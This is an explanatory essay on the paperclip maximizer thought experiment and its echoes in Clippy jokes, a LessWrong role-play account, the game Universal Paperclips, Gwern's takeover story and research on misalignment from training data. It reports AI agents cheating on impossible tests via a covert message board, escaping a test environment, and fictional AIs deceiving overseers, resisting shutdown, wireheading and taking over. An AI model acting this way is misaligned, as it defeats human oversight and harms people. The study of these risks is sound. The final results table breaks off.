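# The paperclip maximizer in popular culture: Clippy, fiction, games and the press

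## The thought experiment and its two readings

The paperclip maximizer is a hypothetical artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the usual telling, the AI is far more capable than any person, and it turns the Earth, its inhabitants and then much of space into paperclips and the factories that make them. Philosophers and AI researchers have used the example since 2003 to argue that a very intelligent machine could be dangerous without bearing anyone ill will. The example has since appeared outside their work in forum jokes about Microsoft's Clippy (the animated paperclip that offered help in Microsoft Office), a browser game, a short story, newspaper articles and a prank on an AI company.

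The story has two versions, which end the same way but differ in where the AI's goal comes from. In the popular version, people tell the AI to make paperclips, and it does so without limit. In the other, people try to give the AI a sensible goal, but the way they build it gives it a pointless one instead.

### Two texts from 2003

The example may have come from either Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, or Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both belonged to the Extropians mailing list, an email forum that the futurist Extropy Institute started in the 1990s. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a searchable archive, includes both among the list's notable members.

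The oldest message anyone has found is one Yudkowsky sent to the list on 11 March 2003. He described a class of hostile AIs that would have none of the qualities a reader might admire, only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that such a goal seems stupid to us because we judge it by our whole moral outlook. He mentioned the paperclips in passing and did not explain how an AI might come to have that goal.

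Bostrom (2003) used the example twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He first used paperclips to illustrate a "completely arbitrary" sole goal, which a superintelligence would defend against any attempt to change it. By superintelligence he meant an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Later in the paper, he imagined well-meaning programmers who make "a big mistake in designing its goal system", after which the AI converts "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip manufacturing facilities. He wrote the paper for a conference held in Baden-Baden from 28 July to 2 August 2003, and the text was on his website by 5 August.

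Yudkowsky's message therefore became public nearly five months before Bostrom's paper. But Bostrom must have written the paper some time before the conference, possibly before March, so the dates don't settle who had the idea first. He cites Yudkowsky in it on two other matters but cites nobody for the paperclips. In February 2018 Yudkowsky told the podcaster Sam Harris that, as far as he knew, the idea was his own. Five years later he offered $200 for a still older message that he remembered writing, but no such message has surfaced. He remembered describing in it an AI that escapes control and fills space with tiny paperclip-shaped molecules.

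Later writers disagree about who came up with the idea. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) named Bostrom as the creator. The *Paperclip Maximizer* reference entry on LessWrong, the discussion forum Yudkowsky founded, at first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men around 2003, and finally Yudkowsky's mailing-list post. The surviving dates support crediting Yudkowsky with the earliest known use, but they don't establish who invented the idea.

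### From a pointless goal to human extinction

The argument begins with a goal that contains no human values. An intelligent machine could have such a goal if the orthogonality thesis is right that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Many people find this hard to accept because they expect a highly intelligent mind to see that paperclips are not worth the trouble. Bostrom expressed the main idea of the thesis in 2003, when he wrote that artificial minds need not share human motives, and he named it later.

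Yudkowsky defended the thesis at length in the conversation with Harris, transcribed as MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018). Suppose a powerful visitor offers our civilization a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip we make. We would become very good at making paperclips. We would also keep growing food, doing research and fending off attackers, because a starving or conquered civilization makes few paperclips. Yudkowsky claims that an AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan just as well as the civilization that wanted the payment. It would only need to keep working out how many paperclips each possible plan would yield, and carry out the plan that yields the most. How many paperclips a plan would yield is a question of fact, so an AI could answer it perfectly without considering what is good.

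The thesis is only that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, which leaves open how likely anyone is to build one. Yudkowsky allowed that some minds, including human ones, do change their values as they grow smarter. Harris put to him the view of the physicist David Deutsch, who expects advanced AI to be an extension of humanity, much as children are, with values continuous with our own. Yudkowsky answered that what a given system does once it is running is an empirical question, which no definition of intelligence can settle. Harris then put Deutsch's doubt more strongly, saying that people would have to be very stupid to build the dangerous kind. That objection works better against the version in which somebody orders the paperclips than against the version in which nobody does.

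Bostrom next argues that greater intelligence would not lead the AI to drop its goal. An agent judges every option by its current goal, including the option of changing that goal. An AI that wants paperclips can foresee that it would make fewer of them if it wanted something else, so it has a reason to keep its goal. Bostrom meant this partly as good news, since by the same logic an AI that starts out friendly would not want to become unfriendly. He limited the argument to agents with a clearly defined top goal, which humans, with their competing drives, may not have.

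Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. By this reasoning, a paperclip maximizer would seek metal and energy to make more paperclips. It would also have a reason to make itself more intelligent, since that would increase production, and to stop people from switching it off, since it would make no paperclips while off. Yudkowsky illustrated the point about survival with a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead."

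The goal hardly matters to this part of the argument. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once suggested that a program built to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might seize the Earth's resources to build itself more computers. There is now some evidence for the general pattern outside thought experiments. In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk, examined an OpenAI test in which more than 1,200 AI agents faced tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. The agents set up an unsanctioned message board and used it to coordinate their cheating. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that they also worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful to the group. These agents had no single lifelong goal of the kind Bostrom described, but they did acquire resources that nobody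 had told them to acquire.

In the last step of the scenario, humans die as a side effect. A reply to the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib (2016) explains this as an opportunity cost: the maximizer does not hate you, but you are made of atoms it could use, and leaving you alive means making fewer paperclips. People are also the most likely to interfere. If the AI's goal has no term for human life, nothing in that goal counts against killing people for either reason.

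Yudkowsky told Harris that newcomers tend to doubt one of two parts of the thought experiment. Those who admire intelligence find the AI's power easy to believe but its goal absurd. Those who think of machines as lifeless and literal readily accept that one would make paperclips endlessly, but can't see how it could beat us. Harris's example of the second group was the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who had said on the same podcast that he would unplug the machine or shoot it.

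### Why paperclips

The object is deliberately dull. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the current form of the LessWrong entry on a sister site, explains that such an AI is unlikely to be built and that paperclips carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. This lets readers attend to the structure of the argument, whereas a noble goal might lead them to debate whether the end justified the means.

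Yudkowsky also told Harris that we might be wrong to dismiss a strange future, because it could hold things of great value that we would appreciate if we understood them. To rule this out, he wanted an object that was worthless "even from a very cosmopolitan perspective". He said that a paperclip still seems pointless however long we look at it.

Choosing paperclips had a drawback for his purposes. They are a manufactured product, so a reader who hears of an AI making them will naturally assume that somebody ordered them.

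### An order or an accident

In most retellings, people give the AI the goal of making paperclips. *Let's make paperclips!*, a blog essay by the computer scientist Arun, gives the popular version: a sufficiently capable AI whose one objective is making paperclips may acquire resources, resist being switched off and convert everything it can reach. Bostrom himself told it this way in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where the AI manages production in a factory and has paperclip output as its final goal. This is called an outer alignment failure, meaning that people give the AI the wrong goal and it pursues that goal.

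Yudkowsky told Harris that the story "got a little bit distorted" in the retelling, until it was about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe. He objected that the first general AI will come out of a research laboratory, and that the people there "are not dumb enough" to tell it to make paperclips. Films, he said, need someone to be stupid because they need a plot. He worried instead that nobody knows how to make an AI adopt a chosen goal and keep it. In his version, the builders try to give the AI a worthwhile goal and fail, and it ends up pursuing something that looks random from outside, such as a tiny molecular shape that happens to resemble a paperclip. This is an inner alignment failure, in which training leaves an AI with a goal other than the one its builders chose.

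The LessWrong post *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* distinguishes the two readings with two versions of a story. In the first, John asks Mary, a superintelligent AI, for as many paperclips as she can get. She empties his bank account, opens factories and eventually kills everyone who might turn her off. The post argues that this version makes Mary resemble an evil genie, who twists John's words but might have served him well if he had chosen them better. In the second, John asks for ten paperclips or a holiday in Bali, and Mary makes mountains of paperclips anyway because of some quirk in her design and training data.

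If the order is at fault, a more careful one might avert the disaster, and the work is to find out what we want and say it precisely. Better wording does not help if the fault lies in how the AI acquired its goal.

Neither text from 2003 fits this division neatly. In his message, Yudkowsky doesn't say how the hostile AI got its goal, so the evidence that he intended an inner alignment failure comes from his own statements from 2018 onward. Bostrom's programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, but they never ask for paperclips. Still, he ends the passage by warning that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, "because we might get it", which is the moral of a genie story. The popular version is therefore a fair simplification of Bostrom, though it may well distort what Yudkowsky had in mind.

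### The squiggle maximizer

In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that the lesson of the popular reading was "false and not valuable". In reply, a puzzled LessWrong user pointed out in a post that the example was used almost everywhere, including in Bostrom's book and well-known introductions to AI risk. Another user wondered why Yudkowsky had let the misreading stand for more than a decade.

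LessWrong's editors acted on the complaint in 2023 and renamed the entry "squiggle maximizer". The new name refers to the tiny molecular shapes in Yudkowsky's account and was meant to stress that the AI acquires its goal by accident. The Alignment Forum version now opens with "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles", and a historical note explains that many readers had taken the example for an outer alignment failure. LessWrong's record of changes shows that an early draft of the note stated as fact that the intended lesson was inner alignment failure. A later editor changed this to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" it. Much of the entry's description still has the AI counting paperclips.

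Several users objected. One argued that the two names stand for different ideas, since an AI that literally maximizes paperclips, as people usually understand the phrase, is not a squiggle maximizer, and a common origin doesn't make the two ideas the same. Another disliked that the change had relabelled older posts and removed from the record a concept people had used. A third asked why molecular squiggles should be a more likely outcome than paperclips or anything else. A partial answer is that if each object scores one point, the AI does best by making each object as small as it can, which favours molecules over paperclips. But that is a guess about detail, and the argument holds as long as the result is worthless.

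Some of the same users defended the popular version as a teaching story. A newcomer can understand it from two sentences, without having to believe that events will unfold in exactly that way. It also has a true lesson of its own, that a system pursuing a stated target to the letter can wreck whatever the target was meant to serve. But a listener who notices that no laboratory would give such an order may dismiss the danger too.

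Both versions end with the same heap of paperclips, so the ending doesn't show which one a game, story or news article uses. In the cases that follow, readers can identify the version by looking at where the AI got its goal.

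## The Clippy account on LessWrong and the jokes about Microsoft's assistant

The paperclip maximizer's nickname, Clippy, comes from the default character of Microsoft's Office Assistant, a help feature that first shipped with Office 97. The character's official name was Clippit, but hardly anyone used it. According to Office Watch's *Clippy at 30* (2026), Microsoft finished Office 97 in November 1996 and released it in January 1997. The company turned the assistant off by default in Office XP in 2001 and removed it in Office 2007.

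### "It looks like you're writing a letter"

Steven Sinofsky, who ran the Office 97 design team, explained the aim in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*. Most workplaces had a guru, the one person who had mastered the software and helped everyone else with it, and his team tried to build that person into Office. The assistant took questions in ordinary language. It also tracked what people had done over the last few minutes and used probability models from Microsoft Research to guess what they were trying to do. The cartoon was meant to make all this feel friendly.

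The guessing worked badly because Office had too many commands. Sinofsky singled out one prompt as "really the mistake". If someone opened a new Word document, typed "Dear" and a name and pressed return, Microsoft's Clippy popped up, said they seemed to be writing a letter and asked whether they would like help. Anyone who said yes got a complicated wizard with options that mostly went unused. People have used the prompt's opening words as a template for jokes ever since. *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), Gwern Branwen's short story about a runaway AI, takes its title from them.

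Office Watch also lists complaints that Microsoft's Clippy gave the same tips to a first-day temp and a 20-year veteran, kept offering them after people had refused, and was hard to switch off. Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher whose work had encouraged Microsoft to give its software a face, recalled in Gizmodo that the company came to him in 1998 for evidence that the character could be improved. By then there were "I hate Clippy" websites and T-shirts in many languages.

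The jokes outlived the product by many years. *Intelligent Failures* (Baym, Shifman and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1,148 memes about Microsoft's Clippy from five sites and concluded that the humour depends on a contrast between types of intelligence. The character often has too much of one type and too little of another, especially interpersonal intelligence. A paperclip maximizer's abilities are also uneven, which helps explain why the joke transfers so easily. But Microsoft's Clippy failed because it didn't understand what people wanted, whereas a superintelligent paperclip maximizer might understand this perfectly well and have no reason to act on it.

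### How the name passed to the AI

Yudkowsky said he chose paperclips because they are worthless, but LessWrong users connected them to Microsoft's assistant, Clippy. On the forum's old wiki, the address for "Clippy" leads to the entry on the paperclip maximizer. Some users called any AI of this kind "clippy", and a rival that wanted staples "staply".

Decision theory discussions used a clippy, which wants paperclips, and a staply, which wants staples, as two agents with different goals and no other conflict. In one puzzle, a clippy had to choose between 10<sup>10</sup> paperclips and 10<sup>20</sup> staples. A user argued that it should take the staples, because in about half of all parallel universes the roles would be reversed, and a staply reasoning in the same way would choose paperclips. Paperclips served here as a measure of value, and nobody in the discussion was worried about the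 end of the world.

The old wiki entry on LessWrong also points to a Facebook page, Clippius Maximus, which comments on current events as a paperclip maximizer would see them. The entry lists this page alongside the best-known product of the joke, a LessWrong account whose writer stayed in character as a paperclip maximizer.

### The Clippy account

The Clippy account was active by early 2010. According to the wiki, the character is a "non-FOOMed" paperclip maximizer, meaning an AI of roughly human ability that has not yet gone through runaway self-improvement ("FOOM" in LessWrong slang). The account's page, *User:Clippy*, has a list of frequently asked questions, which the writer started because so many people wanted to know what maximizing paperclips involved.

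Much of the humor came from the account's word choice. *All of Clippy's Comments + Replies*, a page of the account's posts, is full of thanks to people who had bought paperclips or answered politely, usually followed by "You're a good human". Clippy called LessWrong "this internet website". When it referred to a mother's basement as a "maternal genetic progenitor's subterranean indoor facility", one user pointed out that robots talk like this mainly in films, so the phrasing was evidence of a human pretending to be one.

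The Clippy account's character said that it came from "humans that wanted more paperclips", as in the popular version of the thought experiment.

A user named Kevin offered the Clippy character 10<sup>20</sup> kilograms of paperclips, about 1/700 of the Moon's mass, for $50,000, with delivery in 50 years, and the character accepted. It also said that it had given $1,000 to the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, and that this was almost all its money, which it had earned from contract jobs online. One user objected that such claims were easy to make and that Kevin might lie about being paid. The character answered that doubters could ask other people whether the institute had received the gift. Another user conceded that anyone who really spent large sums on a credible promise of more paperclips than a person could ever use was probably a paperclip maximizer, though possibly a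 human one with an unusual brain injury.

In a later thread, the character asked for help joining human society. It said it had a humanoid robot that could pass for a stocky man of 24 to 35 and contained no metal parts. It wanted an engineering or programming job and a cheap room in a large American or Canadian city, ideally near a LessWrong meetup. One user offered it a job at a factory that melted down surplus paperclips. Another asked whether the cooking utensils would be safe, and the character proposed leaving a deposit equal to the value of all the metal objects in the house. It added that turning a few pans into paperclips would be a waste, because it cared about the number of paperclips in the long term and needed the goodwill of the few people willing to house it.

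The account also posed a decision puzzle. A being called Clipmega knows a better way to make paperclips and will reveal it only if it predicts that humans will send it a million paperclips afterwards. Once the method is out, anyone can use it and pass it on without sending any paperclips, so a group called the Alphas proposes to make everybody who benefits contribute. The writer presented this as a variant of counterfactual mugging. In that puzzle, a predictor asks you for money after you lose a coin toss. It tells you that it would have rewarded you if you had won, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after losing.

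One user replied that the comparison failed because the timing differed. An agent that considers only what its choices can cause would back the Alphas' plan before Clipmega decides, when the plan might still influence the decision. After the decision, the agent would see no point in paying. Another user suggested handing over the million at once and taxing everyone a fraction of a paperclip.

### Paperclips or the paperclip counter

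The best argument in the account's comments is about wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to measure. Suppose an AI has a sensor that counts paperclips. It can raise the count by making paperclips or by tampering with the sensor. If its goal is a high reading, tampering is much less work.

The character held that a true paperclip maximizer would not be tempted to tamper with its own reading of how many paperclips there are. Such an AI knows that the reading loses its value to the extent that it has been forced upwards. The reasoning resembles Bostrom's argument that an AI would keep its goal. The AI judges tampering by its current goal, predicts that it will produce no paperclips, and continues making them instead. The character allowed that an outsider could still feed the AI false data, but the AI would not have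 chosen that deception.

One user replied by asking how such an AI defines the true state of the world, and how it tells actions that bring its sensors closer to that state from actions that take them further away. The question is hard because an AI learns about the world only through its sensors and the model it builds from them. To pursue actual paperclips, it needs a goal that identifies the paperclips in that model and ignores the reading on the counter.

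The argument holds for an agent that already values paperclips, and it corrects a common hope that a powerful AI would just change its own readings and leave everyone alone. But it doesn't help people build an agent with a particular goal. If they train an AI by rewarding high readings, they may well get one that cares about readings. The Clippy account, a joke based on the popular version of the story, ran into the problem that Yudkowsky thought that version left out.

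### What the users made of it

Users disagreed about the Clippy account. One was delighted to get a reply from "one of the most well-loved LW celebrities". Another inferred that the community supported the account from its more than 2,000 karma points, the forum's running total of votes. A third called the character obnoxious and disputed that inference, arguing that a high total mostly reflects time spent on the site because people vote up far more often than they vote down.

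One user complained that "novelty accounts" would lower the quality of discussion if everyone started making them. Clippy's writer repeated the complaint almost word for word, directing it at the user's own jokey username. The user wedrifid had no objection to extra accounts made for humour, but made the more serious allegation that the writer was keeping some accounts secret and lying about them. Wedrifid promised to vote down every comment by the Clippy account until its owner gave it up, and urged others to do the same.

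Some users looked for inconsistencies within the fiction. One argued that a real paperclip maximizer should, by its own standards, stop presenting itself as one. Another replied that it could run one account as a paperclip maximizer and another as a human. The first user agreed that this was a far better plan, because the AI could then test which approach led to more paperclips.

### What the role-play taught

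The Clippy account illustrated how an alien goal can produce familiar behaviour, and did so more quickly than a definition of instrumental convergence usually does. When asked what would stop it from murdering somebody it disliked, the character replied that the person might still be useful for paperclip production. Its offer of a deposit for the saucepans followed the same logic. It was polite and kept its bargains because doing so led to more paperclips, and a reader could work out what would happen once that was no longer true.

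The users' questions also showed how much the instruction to make as many paperclips as possible leaves open. One user asked whether the character was maximizing the number of paperclips that would ever exist, their average density in the universe, or their number multiplied by how long each one lasted. In an infinite universe, any of these quantities may lack a definite value. At one point the history of paperclip design confused the character, and it had to decide what it meant by a paperclip. It settled on an object that can hold sheets of paper together without permanently altering them, apart from creases, and added a rule about how tightly the wire may bend. It did not count itself as a paperclip, and it said its duty would be to convert itself once everything else had become paperclips.

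But a paperclip maximizer that chats and haggles is also misleading. One user took the fiction at face value and pointed out that an AI of about human ability that wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and might improve itself at any moment, should be switched off at once. Bargaining with it, the user wrote, was "extremely, stupidly dangerous", and it was weird that others treated it as harmless and cute. The character needed the forum's goodwill because it was weak, whereas the AI in the thought experiment is dangerous because it no longer needs anyone's goodwill. The role-play could never show that stage without ending the conversation.

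People also disagreed about whether the character was evil. One side compared a paperclip maximizer to a virus or an asteroid, which can do terrible harm but has no moral sense that could have gone wrong. The other side held that anything that talks and behaves like a person is a person, that people can be evil, and that this one was. The same weakness of the format affected this dispute, because years of friendly conversation had made the second view easier to hold about the character than about the AI Bostrom described.

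### Microsoft's Clippy as a friend

Outside LessWrong, Microsoft's Clippy was becoming popular. Sinofsky noticed the change on college recruiting trips as early as 2002 or 2003, when students who used to mock the feature began telling him they missed it.

On 7 August 2025 Louis Rossmann, a YouTuber who campaigns for consumer rights, posted a video asking viewers to make Clippy, Microsoft's old assistant, their profile picture. As Hamilton (2025) recounts in *Clippy PFP Movement / Change Your Profile Picture to Clippy*, Rossmann began with an allegation that Meta tracked when teenage girls deleted their selfies and then showed them beauty advertisements. He said Clippy never sold anybody's information and "just wanted to help". He wanted a company's boss to log into the office chat and see 10,000 Clippy profile pictures.

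Within five days the video had 2.3 million views and over 39,000 comments, according to The Daily Dot (2025). Many supporters wrote variations on "Clippy would never", saying for example that it would never take your data to train AI. Rossmann argued that standards had fallen so far that one of the worst annoyances of the 1990s would now be welcome.

The campaign opposed data harvesting, forced subscriptions and products that owners are not allowed to repair. Rossmann made the paperclip an emblem of software with good intentions and too little power to do harm, which is nearly the reverse of its meaning on LessWrong, where it stands for an AI with no concern for people. Good intentions would be less reassuring in a more capable assistant, since the AI in the popular version of the thought experiment is also doing what somebody asked.

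Two months later Microsoft brought the character back as a hidden joke. On 23 October 2025 the company introduced Mico, an animated blob that accompanied the voice mode of its AI assistant, Copilot. Windows Central's *Microsoft's new Copilot has a secret* (2025) explained that tapping Mico repeatedly turned it into an animated version of the old paperclip, which users could not set as their default. MacRumors' *Microsoft's Clippy Returns as Easter Egg in 'Humanist AI' Copilot Update* (2025) called it a cameo. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted "Clippy is back!" with a video, but PC Gamer's *Microsoft resurrects Clippy in Copilot* described it as only "Mico in a paperclip suit".

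Microsoft had tried to learn from Clippy when it designed Mico, which Newsday (2025) noted was easy to switch off. But Microsoft also retired Mico as a core feature in August 2026, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Farewell, Mico*. Begeek's *Mico perd sa place dans Copilot Voice et rejoint Learn Live* (2026) adds that the blob-shaped character became a tutor in a study feature.

In the essay *Clippy Wants You Dead*, the American comedian Michael Ian Black (2026) wonders whether a run of failures at airlines, banks and government agencies could be an AI probing for weaknesses. He says this isn't the most likely explanation, and cheerfully admits that he has "very little idea" what he is talking about. His evidence is recent news, including Anthropic's statement the same month about AI speeding up its research and an OpenAI test in which agents given impossible tasks escaped their testing environment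 and attacked another company.

The essay refers to Microsoft's Clippy only in its title and in a picture captioned "Soon you will serve me", and it never mentions paperclips. Black evidently expected readers to recognise the character as a murderous AI without being told why. The title also makes the AI malicious, though the thought experiment was designed not to need malice. Black comes closer to the original idea when he imagines an escaped rogue AI trying to finish "some 'impossible task' of its own", with cancelled flights as the first sign.

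## Universal Paperclips and Gwern's story

*Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game that Frank Lantz released on 9 October 2017, goes beyond the stage where the Clippy account had to stop. The player is the AI, and the game continues to the end of the universe. Lantz, who directed the Game Center at New York University, made it to teach himself the programming language JavaScript. It took him nine months instead of the weekend he had planned.

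*Universal Paperclips* is a clicker game, in which the player presses a button to make a number go up and buys things that make it go up faster. *2017*, an essay in the series *50 Years of Text Games*, explains that the genre grew partly out of parodies. In one of them, *Cow Clicker*, each player had a single cow and could click it once every six hours. Its designer meant to criticize addictive Facebook games, but people enjoyed playing it.

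### From one button to the end of the universe

The game opens with a counter at zero and a button for making one paperclip. The player sells the paperclips, adjusts the price to demand and buys more wire. Soon machines called AutoClippers make paperclips automatically, and the player puts the profits into marketing, processors and stock trading.

The AI can add computing power only if its human supervisors trust it, so the player solves problems that matter to them, purely to earn that trust. World peace brings 12 points of trust and a cure for male baldness brings 20. Eventually the player bribes the supervisors with hundreds of millions of dollars and releases a fleet of hypnodrones, which end human control of the planet.

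The game then stops using money and customers. Drones collect matter and make it into wire, which factories turn into paperclips. One screen reproduced in *2017* lists 5.9 octillion grams of available matter, about the mass of the Earth.

When the Earth is used up, the player sends self-replicating probes into space. Probes with more independence work better, but some of their descendants undergo "value drift", meaning they stop caring about paperclips and attack the rest. In another of the essay's screenshots, the player has lost about 8% of 77.6 octillion probes this way.

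Once the player has defeated the drifters and used up the universe, the drifters' leader offers the AI exile in a new world, where the game starts again with a small bonus. A player who refuses must dismantle the drones, factories and processors for material, then make the last few paperclips by clicking the original button. The final count is 3×10<sup>55</sup>.

The AI's makers gave it the task of making paperclips, as in the popular version of the thought experiment. Nobody gave the drifters their new goals, so the game also contains a small inner alignment failure, which harms the paperclip maximizer itself. Even if an AI protects its own goal, as Bostrom expected, it might still fail to pass that goal on intact to trillions of copies.

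### How it feels to want paperclips

According to Wired, 450,000 people played the game in its first 11 days, and most of them finished it. The total later reached two million. Lantz told the New Yorker in 2019 that "the meme weather was good for me", because people were already talking about AI safety.

He also thought that the game made the orthogonality thesis easier to believe. He told Wired that an absorbing game shows you "what it means to be fully compelled by an arbitrary goal". The player is an intelligent person who spends hours trying to make paperclips that have no value outside the game.

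An essay in Vice argues that players also act out instrumental convergence. They accumulate money and computing power and keep upgrading themselves because each of these leads to more paperclips, and nobody has to explain the theory to them. The academic paper *The Ontology of Incremental Games* similarly argues that the game teaches its player to think like a machine.

The resemblance is weaker when it comes to the final goal. The game gives people a good sense of pursuing an arbitrary goal, but not of having no other values, because players make paperclips to enjoy themselves. Lantz acknowledged this when he said that it's fun to make the number go up. Players can close the browser when they get bored. Some accept exile just to play again, whereas a paperclip maximizer would accept only if it expected more paperclips.

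Yudkowsky told Wired that the game's AI behaves much as a superintelligence might. It plans ahead and holds back the hypnodrones until it is ready, and "there isn't a long, drawn-out fight with the humans". He approved of the AI's strategy, but the game's premise is the popular version of the paperclip maximizer that he later called distorted.

Not everyone took a lesson from *Universal Paperclips*. Emanuel Maiberg, who reviewed the game for Vice, played until 2 a.m. and woke two hours later wanting to continue. He quoted Bostrom's explanation of the thought experiment but wrote that he couldn't "figure out what Lantz is trying to say". He compared himself to someone who watches *Apocalypse Now* to get excited about war.

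Other critics read the game as a satire of capitalism, with financial markets as the intelligence nobody can control. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* found the idea of a single AI taking over remote compared with the political dangers of 2017. By contrast, Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* used the game to introduce Bostrom's argument and quoted his passage about programmers who make a mistake. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI* repeated the old joke about Microsoft's Clippy in its subtitle, "Hi! It looks like you're trying to enslave humanity..."

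### An AI that thinks it might be Clippy

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, wrote *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* to show how an AI might take over using only techniques and trends known in 2022. He linked many of the story's sentences to research papers.

In the story, a researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts a routine experiment and goes out for the evening. The program, HQU, practises a huge range of tasks, each with a numerical reward. During the night it develops a concept of itself as an agent in a world. It then comes across an old web page, a dialogue with an evil AI named Clippy that turns on people to make paperclips. HQU has learned to predict text by working out what the writer or character is like, and it notices that Clippy's situation matches its own. It assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy.

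Later HQU reads a review of a game about filling the universe with paperclips, presumably a nod to Lantz. HQU imagines how Clippy's story would end, with Clippy in control of the computers that set its reward. The reward HQU imagines is far larger than any it has ever received.

The story gives no figure for how much larger the reward is. Suppose, for illustration, that it is a billion times the reward for an ordinary task, and that acting like Clippy earns nothing if HQU isn't Clippy. With a 0.001% chance, or one in 100,000, that HQU is Clippy, acting like Clippy earns an average of 10,000 ordinary rewards (a billion divided by 100,000), while doing the assigned task earns one. Acting like Clippy has the higher average reward whenever the imagined reward is more than 100,000 times the ordinary one. Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies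 believing in God, works the same way.

HQU starts to favour actions that it thinks Clippy would take, and then treats those actions as evidence that it is Clippy. Its estimate of the probability that it is Clippy rises to 0.1%, and the same calculation now gives a million ordinary rewards. HQU has now become Gwern's Clippy. It escapes from the company, takes control of computers around the world and wipes out humanity.

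Gwern's Clippy does this to secure its reward, not to make paperclips. By the end, its computers are safe and it can "maximize its reward in peace forever". This is wireheading, but Clippy doesn't leave people alone, because they could switch the computers off or change the reward back. The story is closer to Yudkowsky's version than to the popular one, since nobody asked HQU for anything like this. HQU knows that its makers would call the result cheating, but it doesn't care.

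Readers on LessWrong questioned this mechanism. One pointed out that training reinforces actions that earned a reward in the past, which doesn't necessarily produce an AI that calculates future rewards and pursues the largest. Another asked why HQU didn't conclude from all the writing about friendly AI that it was a friendly AI. The best reply was that stories about friendly AI give HQU no reason to expect a bigger reward. With that answer the plot still works, but the wager depends on HQU already caring about reward above everything else, and the text about Clippy only suggests a way to get it.

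### Praise, links and ponies

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* impressed many commenters on LessWrong. One called it the most cutting-edge "pseudo-technical depiction" of an AI takeover so far, and another said the number of links gave them "mild existential terror". A moderator featured the post and hoped that all stories even vaguely like it would remain fiction.

Others found the story hard to follow. One reader who already knew most of the research read the opening several times and still couldn't work out how HQU's layers of training fitted together. Some doubted the later stages, because controlling the world's computers doesn't give an AI factories, mines or power stations that run without people.

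The user LGS complained that many links did not support the claims attached to them. LGS's example was a link citing MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program, as evidence that a neural network can learn to search through possible moves internally. LGS objected that MuZero's programmers had built the search in by hand. Another user answered that the network learns to predict the results of that search, so it might learn to do some searching itself. LGS replied that there was no evidence of this in the MuZero paper.

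The user Jiro called the links a Gish gallop, a debating trick in which a speaker makes more claims than an opponent has time to refute. One defender replied that a Gish gallop consists of separate arguments, whereas these links supported the steps of a single argument. Rob Bensinger objected that Jiro was accusing Gwern of dishonesty without showing that any link failed. Commenters then argued at length about whether "plausible" means more or less likely than "possible". The charge of trickery was weak, but LGS's complaint was fair, since a link that doesn't support a step does not strengthen it.

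Gwern considered publishing the story twice on one page, first without links and then with them. He hoped readers would dismiss it as made-up jargon and then discover how much of it came from real papers. He settled on a reading mode that hides the links until the reader reaches the end.

The most upvoted reply came from iceman, who wrote *Friendship is Optimal*, a 2012 work of *My Little Pony* fan fiction. In it, a games company builds an AI called CelestAI to satisfy human values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI persuades people to upload their minds into a virtual pony world and turns the Earth into computers to run it. Iceman argued that CelestAI was more likely than Clippy, because the internet contains more about ponies than about paperclips and more people would try to build it. He wrote the comment partly for any AI that might read it during training, and included links to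 episode transcripts in case the AI couldn't process video yet.

Another user suggested flooding the internet with stories about friendly AI, so that a future system would recognise itself in those instead. A third worried that search engines could find Gwern's story, since it describes an AI that goes bad after reading about a bad AI.

### Can stories about bad AI make AI bad?

The researcher Alex Turner raised this possibility under his LessWrong username, TurnTrout (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. Language models learn from text that includes decades of predictions that AI will deceive people and resist being switched off. A model playing the part of an AI might draw on those predictions to decide how an AI acts.

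Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports some early signs of this. During training, a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from published research transcripts. Turner called the wider theory "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He noticed that real misbehaviour closely resembles what people had predicted online. This may be because the predictions were right, because researchers find only what they look for, or because the models learned from the predictions. In a comment on the article, a science fiction writer favoured the first explanation, arguing that AIs in fiction seek power because it is sensible for them to do so.

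Separating these explanations requires models that differ only in what their training text says about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained such models in *Alignment Pretraining*, using language models of 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, along with villainous non-human characters. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

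The team then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with a good and a bad option for an AI assistant. The results below are from before the models had any training as assistants. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the middle column but not those in the last.

| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios the documents covered | Bad choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
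| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
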